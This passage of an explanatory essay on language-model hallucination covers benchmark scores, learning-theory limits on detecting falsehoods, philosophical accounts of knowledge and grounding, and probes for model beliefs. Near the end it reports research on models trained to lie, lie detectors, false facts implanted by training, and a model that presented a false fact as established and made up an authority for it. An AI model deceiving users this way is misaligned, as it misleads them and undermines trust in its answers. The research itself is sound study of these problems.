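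That is not much lower than Grok 4's rate a year earlier, and it is higher than the 48% that Artificial Analysis found for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the questions have changed and the ones Fable misses are probably harder. Still, the rise in the top score from just above zero to 67 seems to come more from models' greater knowledge than from a greater tendency to abstain.

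The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, also has 4%, and next comes LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, with 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining most questions, however little it knows. The other rows in this table are invented to show how the measures differ:

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
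| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Small model that declines most questions | 5% | 8% | 87% | −3 | 8% |
| Large model that declines when unsure | 60% | 2% | 38% | 58 | 5% |
| Model that knows nearly everything | 99% | 1% | 0% | 98 | 100% |

The small model has a low hallucination rate, yet most of the answers it gives are wrong. The model in the bottom row has the worst possible rate because it guessed on the only question it didn't know. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, so it is informative only alongside the share of questions the model gets right.

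Gemini 4 Carbon has a low error rate, but it also gets fewer questions right. Fable has the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, at different reasoning settings. Carbon therefore scores no more than 64, and since it makes so few errors, it must get at most about 65% of the questions right at its medium setting. Fable is still the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. At a penalty of 9, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 if it didn't become more cautious, while the invented large model would score 60 − 9 × 2 = 42.

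## Is it provably impossible to detect falsehoods from true text alone?

Terven and colleagues trained their selector on answers marked right or wrong, and most probes need such labels too. Pretraining text doesn't have them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved that if a detector has to judge everything a model might say, it usually cannot learn to recognise falsehoods from true text alone, however much it reads. Their proof builds on a theory of language learning from the 1960s.

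### Detection in the limit

Mark Gold published that theory in 1967. In his model, a learner has a list of possible languages, sees sentences from one of them, and has to identify which one. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) compares this learner to a child, who hears many correct sentences and few incorrect ones but has to work out the grammar.

Karbasi and colleagues replace the languages with possible worlds. Each world is a set of statements, the ones that would be true in it. Detection is then a game against an adversary, an imaginary opponent who tries to make the detector fail:

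1. The adversary picks the real world, K, from a list that the detector knows. It also picks G, the set of all statements that the language model can output.
2. At each step, the adversary shows the detector one true statement. It can use any order and repeat itself, but every true statement must appear eventually.
3. The detector can check whether particular statements belong to G or to any world on the list. It then gives a verdict on the model. "Hallucinates" is the right verdict if G contains anything outside K.

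The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its verdicts are right after some finite number of steps. That number can be arbitrarily large, and the detector doesn't have to identify when it has reached that point, but it gets no feedback on its verdicts.

The theorem is that detection is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the real world from the same statements. One direction is easy to prove, because a learner that has identified the real world can check each of the model's statements against it.

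For the other direction, suppose we have a working detector and want to find the real world. We can discard any world that lacks a statement the adversary has shown. The only wrong worlds we never discard this way are those that contain all the truths and some falsehoods. We give each remaining world to the detector as if it were a model's output, and it eventually flags the ones that contain falsehoods. In the end, the first world on the list to pass both tests is the real one.

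These larger worlds cause the difficulty because no true statement ever rules them out. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out when a learner can cope with them. Every world L on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set T of statements from L such that no world L′ on the list satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

Once the learner has seen all of T, no smaller world inside L fits what it has seen, so it can guess L without risking a guess that is too large. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds that the learner needs a way to find these tell-tales. Any finite list of worlds has them, but many infinite lists do not, including the list of all regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

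### An example with whole numbers

Suppose every statement is a positive integer. Either all of them are true, or only the numbers from 1 to n are true, for some n. The language model outputs every positive integer, so it hallucinates unless all of them are true.

The adversary starts by showing the detector the number 1 over and over. The detector must eventually output "hallucinates". If it never did, it would fail in the world where only 1 is true, because it would see exactly the same statements there. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, moves on to 3, and so on.

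Every integer eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model does not hallucinate. Yet the detector has wrongly reported hallucinations infinitely many times. By waiting longer before each new number, the adversary can even make most of the detector's answers wrong.

The world in which every integer is true has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits the smaller world that stops at the largest of them. If we removed the world of all integers from the list, identification would become easy, because the largest number shown would eventually be n, the number at which the actual world stops.

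The example that Karbasi and colleagues present as impossible is also easier than they suggest. In it, the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, and the smallest number shown will eventually be the unknown number itself.

Now suppose someone tells the detector that 17 is false. The model outputs 17, so the detector can conclude that the model hallucinates and never has to change that conclusion. Karbasi and colleagues prove that true-or-false labels always make detection possible for a countable list of worlds (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). With labels, every possible statement eventually appears, marked true or false. The detector reports no hallucination until it reaches a statement marked false that the model can output.

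This strategy works because someone else has labelled every falsehood. It doesn't use the true statements or the list of possible worlds.

### Producing true statements is easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that true text is enough for a different task, generating new true statements. For any countable list of possible worlds, their algorithm eventually does this without error, even if it never identifies which world is real. Each world must contain infinitely many truths, so that there are always new ones to generate.

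For example, suppose the truths are the numbers in an arithmetic progression that has an unknown step, continues upwards forever and may also continue downwards. After seeing 5 and 11, the algorithm can safely output 17, 23 and 29, because the step must divide 6. But no learner can be sure of eventually identifying the progression, for much the same reason as in the integer example.

The general algorithm goes through the list in order. It keeps a world if it fits everything shown so far and lies inside every earlier world that fits, so the kept worlds form a chain, each inside the one before. Eventually the real world joins this chain permanently, and every later world in the chain contains only truths. At step t, the algorithm considers the first t worlds on the list and outputs a new statement from the last one in the chain. Unlike a detector, which has to judge whatever the model says,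 the algorithm can choose its statements.

This approach may confine the algorithm to a smaller and smaller part of the truth. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a model can avoid this. They define breadth as the ability to output every true statement that is missing from the training data, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grows. For most lists of worlds, they show that a large class of models, including next-token predictors, cannot have breadth without hallucinating. A model that could output every true statement and no false ones would reveal which world is real. If the training data also includes labelled falsehoods, a model can have breadth without hallucinating for any countable list of worlds.

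The standard here is very strict, because a model counts as hallucinating if it has any chance of outputting a falsehood. An ordinary language model assigns every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so it fails unless the software excludes unlikely tokens.

The trade-off is also milder with a weaker definition of breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of the truths over its whole run. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it isn't allowed to repeat statements it has been shown, and the adversary can show it the other half before it generates them.

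### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a more sweeping conclusion with a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They treat a model as a program that gives one answer to each question. They number all the models, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and number all the questions. They then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, this might give:

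| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right answer | No | Yes | No |

Every model gets at least one question wrong. If answers can be any text, the right answer to question n can differ from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 3 is then wrong on every question from the third onwards, and every other model is also wrong on infinitely many questions.

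*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a similar argument that every language model will always hallucinate on some questions, however large or well trained it is. The proof shows only that for any list of models, there is a possible set of right answers that every model on the list would get partly wrong. The real facts about birthdays and capitals were not chosen to contradict language models. In Xu and colleagues' version, a program outside the list could compute all the right answers. Their argument does rule out a training method that could learn every possible set of right answers from examples.

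Xu and colleagues also assume that each question has only one right answer, that the model learns only from questions paired with answers, and that it eventually answers a question it hasn't seen. They acknowledge that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about individual models doesn't cover one that can get information in other ways, such as from a database.

One corollary is that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating, in the sense that no model can remove every error under every possible set of right answers. A model that recognised 99% of its errors would still fail this standard, so the corollary doesn't prove that a model can't know when it is wrong.

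Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that infinitely many errors can also be very rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that knows only the first 20 answers is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it gives less than one wrong answer per million questions asked.

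Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make hallucinations as rare as one likes, provided the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions people ask. Their proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions, so it needs an enormous amount of data. An alphabet of 27 characters, for example, gives about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. They offer the proof as a rebuttal of the diagonal argument and don't suggest building such a program.

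### How far the theorems reach real models

Karbasi and colleagues' theorem is about judging a whole model. If a detector has to judge only one statement, true text is always enough in the limit. The detector can call the statement false until it appears in the text. A true statement will eventually appear, and if the statement is false, the detector was right from the start. But this detector would be useless in practice, because it would reject every truth that nobody had yet written down. Success or failure in the limit is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector can catch an invented birthday.

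True text can also contain information about falsehoods. For example, "It is a myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is a true sentence that identifies a false claim. If true text eventually included a denial of every falsehood, no world on the list could contain all the truths of another plus an extra statement, because it would also contain the other world's denial of that statement. Detection would then be possible for any countable list.

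True text can often rule out a falsehood without explicitly denying it. A person has only one birthday, so a page with the right date rules out the other 364. But a law library can list thousands of real court cases without ruling out an invented one, because every record would still be true if that case existed.

Birthdays are easy in the limit, where every truth eventually appears in the training text, but hard for real models, because their training text omits many birthdays. The singleton bound, unlike the detection theorem, addresses this problem of missing data.

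Real text also contains mistakes, and even one can make a falsehood impossible to identify. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, consider worlds in which every statement but one is true. With error-free text, a learner can eventually find the false statement because it is the only one that never appears. If the text may contain one error, the false statement can appear too, and the learner cannot tell which one it is.

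They also studied learners that see pairs of statements and know that exactly one in each pair is true, but not which. Someone who finds two sources that contradict each other may be in a similar position. When only one statement is false, every correct pair must include it, so the learner can find it despite any finite number of mistaken pairs. But contradictions can't generally replace labels. Suppose the truths are either a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, or b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. The pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and (a₃, b₃) fit both possibilities, whereas one statement known to be true would show which is correct.

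Post-training supplies labelled errors when people or programs mark a model's answers as wrong. Karbasi and colleagues see their second theorem as support for training on human feedback, but the theorem assumes that every falsehood eventually gets a correct label. They leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it can still work when some labels are wrong.

A practical detector has to generalise from a small number of labels. In *PARALLAX* (2026), two kinds of probe came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled examples, about 15% of the full training set. A third kind did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500. These results suggest that labels can be useful even when they cover only a small share of falsehoods, although probes on TruthfulQA may partly learn the style of the wrong answers.

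The impossibility theorem does not apply to these probes because they use labels. Access to hidden states alone would not be enough, because a model trained only on true text has no information about the world beyond what is in that text.

Panigrahi and colleagues have begun to add error rates to this theory. They allow a generator to keep making errors forever, as long as the long-run share of steps with an error is at most some rate β. For any β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a set of worlds for which β is the lowest error rate an algorithm can guarantee. For another set, no algorithm can guarantee even one true statement. These sets must be uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already handles every countable set. The rates are worst cases against an adversary, so they don't predict how often a real chatbot will be wrong.

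### Avoiding hallucination by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues respond to Xu and colleagues under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. In a post on OpenAI's website, they write that hallucinations are avoidable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Their example is a system that answers using a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else.

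The database system avoids errors by answering only a narrow range of questions. Xu and colleagues could accept this example, because their argument applies only to models that answer unfamiliar questions. The two sides disagree mainly about how wide a range of questions a model has to answer to count as a useful language model.

Kalai and his co-authors agree that the lack of labelled falsehoods makes pretraining harder, but they expect some errors even with labels. Learning that 3 July is the wrong birthday for one person reveals nothing about anyone else's. Some answers are also too hard to compute, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message, and "I don't know" is a valid response to those questions.

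Abstaining can require less knowledge than answering. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. If its confidence poorly predicts whether its answers are right, it will have to withhold many right answers to avoid the wrong ones, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

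## Can beliefs learned only from text track the truth?

A right answer doesn't show that a model knows something. A model that picks birthdays at random is right one time in 365 without knowing the answer. Philosophers have long asked what separates knowing from being right by luck. One well-known answer, truth-tracking, depends on how a belief would change if the facts were different, so it can apply to a system that has only read about the facts.

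### Nozick's conditions

Suppose you look at a clock that stopped at three o'clock yesterday, and it happens to be three o'clock now. Your belief is true and you have a good reason for it, because clocks are usually right, but you don't know the time. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick tried to explain what is missing. On his account, a person knows a claim if four conditions hold:

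1. The claim is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it in the situation most like the real one in which the claim is false. If you had looked at the stopped clock at five past three, you would still have believed it was three, so your belief isn't sensitive. Adherence requires more than believing a true claim, because the person must also believe it in slightly different situations where it is still true. Someone who reads a true report in a newspaper's first edition, but would have believed the false denial printed in every later edition, fails this condition.

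The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Philosophical Explanations* classes Nozick's theory of knowledge as externalist. On such a theory, whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on how it is connected to the fact, and the believer doesn't have to be aware of the connection. A model could therefore know a fact, in Nozick's sense, without being able to tell that it does.

Nozick noticed a problem with the simple version. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet she surely knows he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick's solution was to hold her method fixed and ask what she would believe if he were ill and she looked at him.

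Another objection is harder to answer. On the tracking account, someone can know one thing and not know what obviously follows from it, which many philosophers find absurd. For example, you see zebras in a zoo. If the pen held some other animal, it would probably be an antelope or a camel, and you would notice, so you count as knowing that they are zebras. But if they were mules painted to look like zebras, you would be fooled, so you don't count as knowing that they aren't painted mules, even though zebras can't be mules. Fred Dretske accepted this result in 1970, in a passage that *Nozick and world tracking* quotes, and Nozick later accepted it too.

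Sensitivity can also be too strict. In an example from Ernest Sosa, you drop a rubbish bag down a chute and believe it will soon be in the basement. You would still believe this if the bag had snagged on the way, yet you seem to know it will be there. Sosa and others prefer a condition called safety, which requires that you not be wrong in any situation that could easily have happened. Sensitivity is also hard to apply to mathematics, because there is no possible situation in which 7 isn't prime. Nozick relied on adherence alone for such truths.

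The philosopher Barrington has added thirteen more counterexamples and argues that the theory really requires a stable causal relationship between a fact and someone's belief in it. These objections are serious for a definition of knowledge, but they matter less if the aim is only to find out which of a model's answers depend on the facts.

### Following a fact into an answer

When a model answers from parametric knowledge, a fact can reach the answer only if someone observes it, people write about it, a developer collects their text, training stores the information in the weights, and the model recalls it. Testing for sensitivity means asking whether a different fact would have led, through these steps, to a different answer. Nobody can rerun history with the fact changed, so the verdicts in the table come from reasoning rather than experiments.

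| The model's answer | Is it right? | What if the fact were different? | Sensitive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympia is the capital of Washington State | Yes | Thousands of texts would name another city | Yes |
| A birthday memorised from a single page | Yes | The page would probably give another date | Probably |
| A birthday the model guessed | By luck | The model would make the same guess | No |
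| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | No | The claim is already false, and the model makes it anyway | No |
| The head of a company, appointed before the knowledge cutoff | Yes | If she had left last week, the training text would be the same | No |

Learning from text does not in itself prevent a belief from tracking the truth. The easiest case is the belief that Olympia is the capital of Washington. Like the model, most people who know this have never been to Olympia. They learned it from an atlas or a teacher, so their belief depends on the facts through other people, as the model's does.

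A fact that appears on one page can pass the sensitivity test and still fail the adherence test. If the developer had left the page out, or the model had seen it at a less favourable point in training, the model might not have learned the date. The wording of the question can matter too, since Ruscio and Thompson found that models recalled some facts in one prompt format and missed them in another. The model would also repeat a typing error on that page, whereas one wrong page about Olympia would not change its answer.

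Writers were claiming that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon decades before anyone went there, so the myth that models find in their training text can't have depended on what anyone saw from the Moon. A model that has learned the correction is in a much better position. If astronauts had seen the wall from the Moon, they would have said so, and the writers who now debunk the claim would be confirming it.

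A model's answer about who runs a company is like the reading on the stopped clock, but the sensitivity test may be too strict here. Someone who returns from a week's hiking without news still seems to know who runs their company, even though they would believe the same thing if that person had resigned during the week. The safety test works better because its result depends on how quickly such facts change and how long ago the cutoff was. Two years after the cutoff, many of a model's beliefs about chief executives are no longer safe, although its beliefs about capitals still are.

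Low probability or disagreement between samples may well reveal the guessed birthday, but probably not the myth or the outdated fact.

All this assumes that a model has beliefs, as Nozick's second condition requires. Several critics deny it.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. They call the text itself "form", and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

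M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish expressions from communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to get across. Understanding means working out the intent from the expression. They argue that a learner trained only on expressions has nothing from which to learn which intent goes with which expression.

In their best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

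The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it. The octopus can't tell what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a leading model of the time, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

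Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the practical prediction but not necessarily against the argument, which covers only systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from data that links texts to each other or to results. For example, computer code on the internet often comes with tests that state what a program should output for a given input. They count such tests as partial grounding, but only for a learner designed to recognise them. Post-training adds human ratings and rewards for correct answers, so today's assistants have learned from more than form in the strict sense.

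The octopus example also shows that replies can track the facts even if the octopus doesn't understand what they mean. If there had been no coconuts on A's island, A would have sent different messages, and the octopus would have learned to give different replies. Its replies therefore depend on the facts, as Nozick's third condition requires. Bender and Koller object to calling anything inside the octopus a belief about coconuts.

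They also point out that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. For example, Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* accepts that models learn very differently from children, but treats this as separate from whether a trained model can represent meaning as an adult does.

### How a model's words could refer

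Hilary Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He could still say something false about elms, because what "elm" refers to depends on how other people use the word, including the experts who can tell the trees apart. Philosophers call this view externalism about meaning.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. A model's training data is only text, but that text has a history. "Coconut" is in the data because people picked coconuts, ate them and wrote about them. They argue that this history may be enough to connect the model's use of the word to actual coconuts. One difficulty is that a parrot's words have a history too, so history alone may not be enough. Externalists often also require that speakers intend to use a word as others do, and it is unclear whether a model has this intention.

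In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière look instead at how training shapes a model's internal states. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), and consider referential grounding the central one. An internal state has referential grounding if the right causal and historical relations connect it to something in the world. For example, if raters reward a model for giving correct dates, training will tend to preserve the internal states that carry information about real dates. Carrying that information becomes the function of those states, much as pumping blood is the function of a heart. They think that human feedback strengthens this kind of grounding but that some models can achieve it in limited areas without feedback. They take no position on whether models understand language.

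Neither reply shows that a model's statements are true. A person who says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon refers to the real wall and the real Moon, so the claim is false rather than meaningless. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model can be wrong about the world in the same way.

### Passing on claims or checking them

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe language models as a technology for passing on what people have already worked out, like writing, print and libraries. In perception and science, by contrast, people start from data about the world, try to reconstruct what produced it, and revise the result when new evidence contradicts it. They argue that nothing in a language model's training is designed to do this. They therefore object to the word "hallucination", because it implies that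 the system can distinguish true representations from false ones.

To test what imitation alone can achieve, they gave people and models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot, which has a round base to trace; and a stove. In a separate task, they asked which object goes best with a compass.

| | Picks the associated object when asked what goes together | Picks the object that would work |
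| --- | --- | --- |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |

Yiu and her colleagues also used a machine that lights up when someone puts a certain block, or sometimes a combination of blocks, on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. ChatGPT and two Google models received written descriptions of the same trials and failed to find it.

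These results are for models from 2023, and GPT-4 was already only nine percentage points behind the children on the harder tool problem. Language models have since contributed to new mathematics, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which they can't have copied from anyone. Probes also show that hidden states often separate true statements from false ones. But the distinction between passing on a claim and checking it still matters, because a system can check a counterexample by calculation but can't check a stranger's birthday that way. People also have to be told facts like that, and Yiu and her colleagues note that young children generally believe what others tell them until other evidence directly contradicts it.

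### Indifference to the truth

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued more bluntly in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. The philosophers call it soft bullshit if the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth, and hard bullshit if the speaker also wants to mislead people about what he or she is doing.

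They argue for the soft version by considering two possibilities. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they must come from what it was designed to do, which is to produce text that resembles human writing. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth, even when its answer is right. They are less sure of the hard version, which depends on controversial views about whether a program can intend anything. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's idea doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent.

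A model that is indifferent to the truth may still give answers that depend on the facts, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that critics often go wrong by inferring how a system works from what its training rewards. Natural selection rewards having descendants rather than true beliefs, but humans came to track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. For instance, someone who can do physics will better predict the next line of a worked example in a physics textbook.

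Hicks and his co-authors accept that true sentences will often be likely ones, but reply that human bullshitters are often accurate too. Their argument is mainly about text prediction. A model that is rewarded for right answers in post-training is no longer trained only to produce human-sounding text, though rewarding accuracy alone also encourages it to guess.

### Four tests for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models have beliefs. They propose looking inside the model for something that functions as a belief, and suggest four tests that it could meet to varying degrees.

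| Test | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should have learned | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change with the wording | It treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | One direction in the hidden states separates true from false for both cities and plants |
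| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | If researchers flip "umbrellas keep people dry" to false, the model stops recommending an umbrella |

Researchers can often find out what people believe without examining their brains. They can offer bets, or pay people according to the Brier score of their forecasts, so that people expect to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive money and might not care about it. Damani and colleagues later used the Brier score as a training reward, but training changes the model, so this doesn't simply reveal what it believed before.

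Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. The requirement may seem odd, since people can have reasonable beliefs that are false. A developer could also fill the training text with lies and produce a model that is reasonable but wrong about nearly everything. Herrmann and Levinstein expect researchers to look for false beliefs once a method works on true ones, and that is the step that matters for hallucinations.

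Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other, so a model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. But Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that many properties other than truth also pass this test.

They include uniformity partly for convenience. If a model stored the truth about cities in one way and the truth about plants in another, it might still have beliefs, but nobody could use a probe trained on cities to find out what the model believed about plants. The evidence for uniformity was weak when they wrote. More recent studies have found directions that work across many subjects, though researchers have had trouble showing that models use them.

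Use is the hardest to test because what someone does depends on their goals as well as their beliefs. For example, an honest adviser and a con artist both benefit from knowing the facts, but they tell people different things.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie-detection methods on models whose beliefs were at least partly known. The study used 13 reasoning models specially trained to state the opposite of what they believe, and confirmed their beliefs from the reasoning they wrote before answering. It compared four methods: two kinds of probe, a classifier based on token probabilities, and a language model that read the written reasoning. When 31 ordinary models followed prompts to lie, all four methods worked better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, both probes and the classifier did much worse. Only the method that read the reasoning still did well, with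 a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

A model that passed all four tests would have beliefs, but some of them might not be sensitive to the facts. It could be accurate in general and still believe the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, apply it consistently and rely on it when planning an imaginary trip there.

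### Learning which authors to trust

Pretraining text isn't labelled as true or false, so it isn't obvious how a model could learn the difference. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models learn to recognise reliable authors. People who are right about vaccines tend to be right about other things and may also write in a similar style. A model that groups such authors together can predict their text better, including on subjects it has rarely seen them discuss.

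They tested this with Alpaca, an early post-trained model, and TruthfulQA. A probe given only the question could predict to some extent whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of the cases it flags that are relevant.) They then trained the model further on true or false answers and tested it on unrelated questions. The table shows how often human graders found its answers truthful.

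| Further training | Other TruthfulQA questions | A separate set of misconceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia | 15% | 45% |

A model can't learn anything about the weather from the truth about blood types and personality, so something more general must have changed. But the model may not have gained a grasp of truth. The researchers note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn that from the examples. On the separate set, the improvement from 54% to 59% was well within the margin of error. The drop after training on false answers was much clearer.

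In a second experiment, the researchers invented arithmetic symbols and controlled which authors in the training data used them reliably. Each symbol had a correct meaning and an incorrect one. For example, a symbol might correctly mean addition, giving 5 for 3 and 2, but an author who wrongly took it to mean subtraction would give 1. In one version of the training data, some authors were right about nearly every symbol and others were wrong about nearly all of them. In the other version, each author was right about some symbols and wrong about others, with little overlap between authors.

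The researchers then asked the model to continue equations by an author it had never seen use a particular symbol. In the first version, the model tended to give the correct result if the author had been right about the other symbols. In the second version, the model showed no such pattern and gave wrong results even for the most reliable author. The data contained the correct meaning of every symbol in both versions, but the second had no group of authors who were right about everything.

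When reliable authors existed, probes could read both the correct and the incorrect result from the model's hidden states, whichever author it was imitating. The model had apparently computed both and then output the one that matched the author. This would fit von Klinski and colleagues' finding that many truth probes fail when a model plays a character who rejects established facts.

### Comparing a statement with memory

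Ravfogel and colleagues removed differences in style altogether. Their artificial texts each contain two statements, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both statements are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. With a very large number of possible answers, telling the two kinds of text apart reduces the average error in predicting the second answer by

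H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per text. The benefit is a full bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even that was enough. With 99% true texts, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and a direction separating true from false appeared abruptly after about 7,500. It also appeared, more slowly, with 99.9% true texts. It did not appear when every text was true.

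The researchers could also work out how the model does it. In a simplified form, it adds up four terms:

recalled answer − written answer + subject that the written answer belongs to − actual subject

For "France, Paris" this is Paris − Paris + France − France, which is zero. For "France, Rome" it is Paris − Rome + Italy − France, and nothing cancels. The hidden state is therefore smaller after a true statement. The next step rescales every hidden state to the same size, which amplifies whatever else a small one contains, so the model predicts the second answer more confidently after a true statement.

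Llama 3 8B's behaviour fits this account, although its internal mechanism is probably more complicated. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability of the right answer in a third sentence was about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting the hidden states towards the average for true statements generally raised that probability again.

It is less clear that real text has the necessary pattern, in which false claims cluster together. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed about 71,000 mentions of events in 2,913 articles and found that two "false" events occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. "The attack did not take place" counts as a false event even if the sentence is true, so this is weak evidence that false claims cluster.

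If real models do work this way, the signal would compare a statement with facts the model has memorised. It could therefore expose a wrong capital, but it wouldn't help with an invented birthday if the model never learned the real one. The experiments also define "true" as the most common answer for that subject in the training data, so a memorised myth would count as true.

A model might get around the second problem by learning which authors are reliable. If the people who debunk the Great Wall myth are also right about many other things, a model could give their answer even when they are outnumbered. Its answer would then depend on the facts because theirs does. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this can't work on subjects where the training text contains no true statements.

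## Do models revise their answers when the evidence changes?

A model that learned an answer from reliable sources will keep giving it after the facts change, because its weights don't change between training runs. New evidence can still reach the model through the prompt, where it may conflict with what the model learned in training.

### Two kinds of revision

Training a model on new text changes its weights and so affects every later conversation, even if the text is false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models believe false facts that researchers train into them, such as the claim that Bashar al-Assad's forces crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024, which actually overthrew him. Fu and colleagues found that learning a fact this way doesn't automatically update a model's judgement of what it knows.

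During a conversation, the prompt changes but the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a user writes that a company's chief executive resigned this morning and names her successor. That sentence can influence every later token, so the model can use the new name, draft a letter of congratulation and correct its earlier answer. The weights still favour the old name, even though the model's behaviour looks just like a change of belief, and the next conversation starts from those weights. Chatbots that seem to remember past conversations usually save notes and add them to later prompts.

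A model may reveal that a fact is only in the prompt by citing the prompt as its source. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to treat such facts as its own knowledge. On some tests, it then adopted new false facts from the prompt almost as often as models trained directly on those facts. One response presented a false fact as established, made up an authority for it and dismissed the true fact as outdated. A reader could not tell from that response that the model would no longer hold the false belief in the next conversation.

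### What a rational reviser would do

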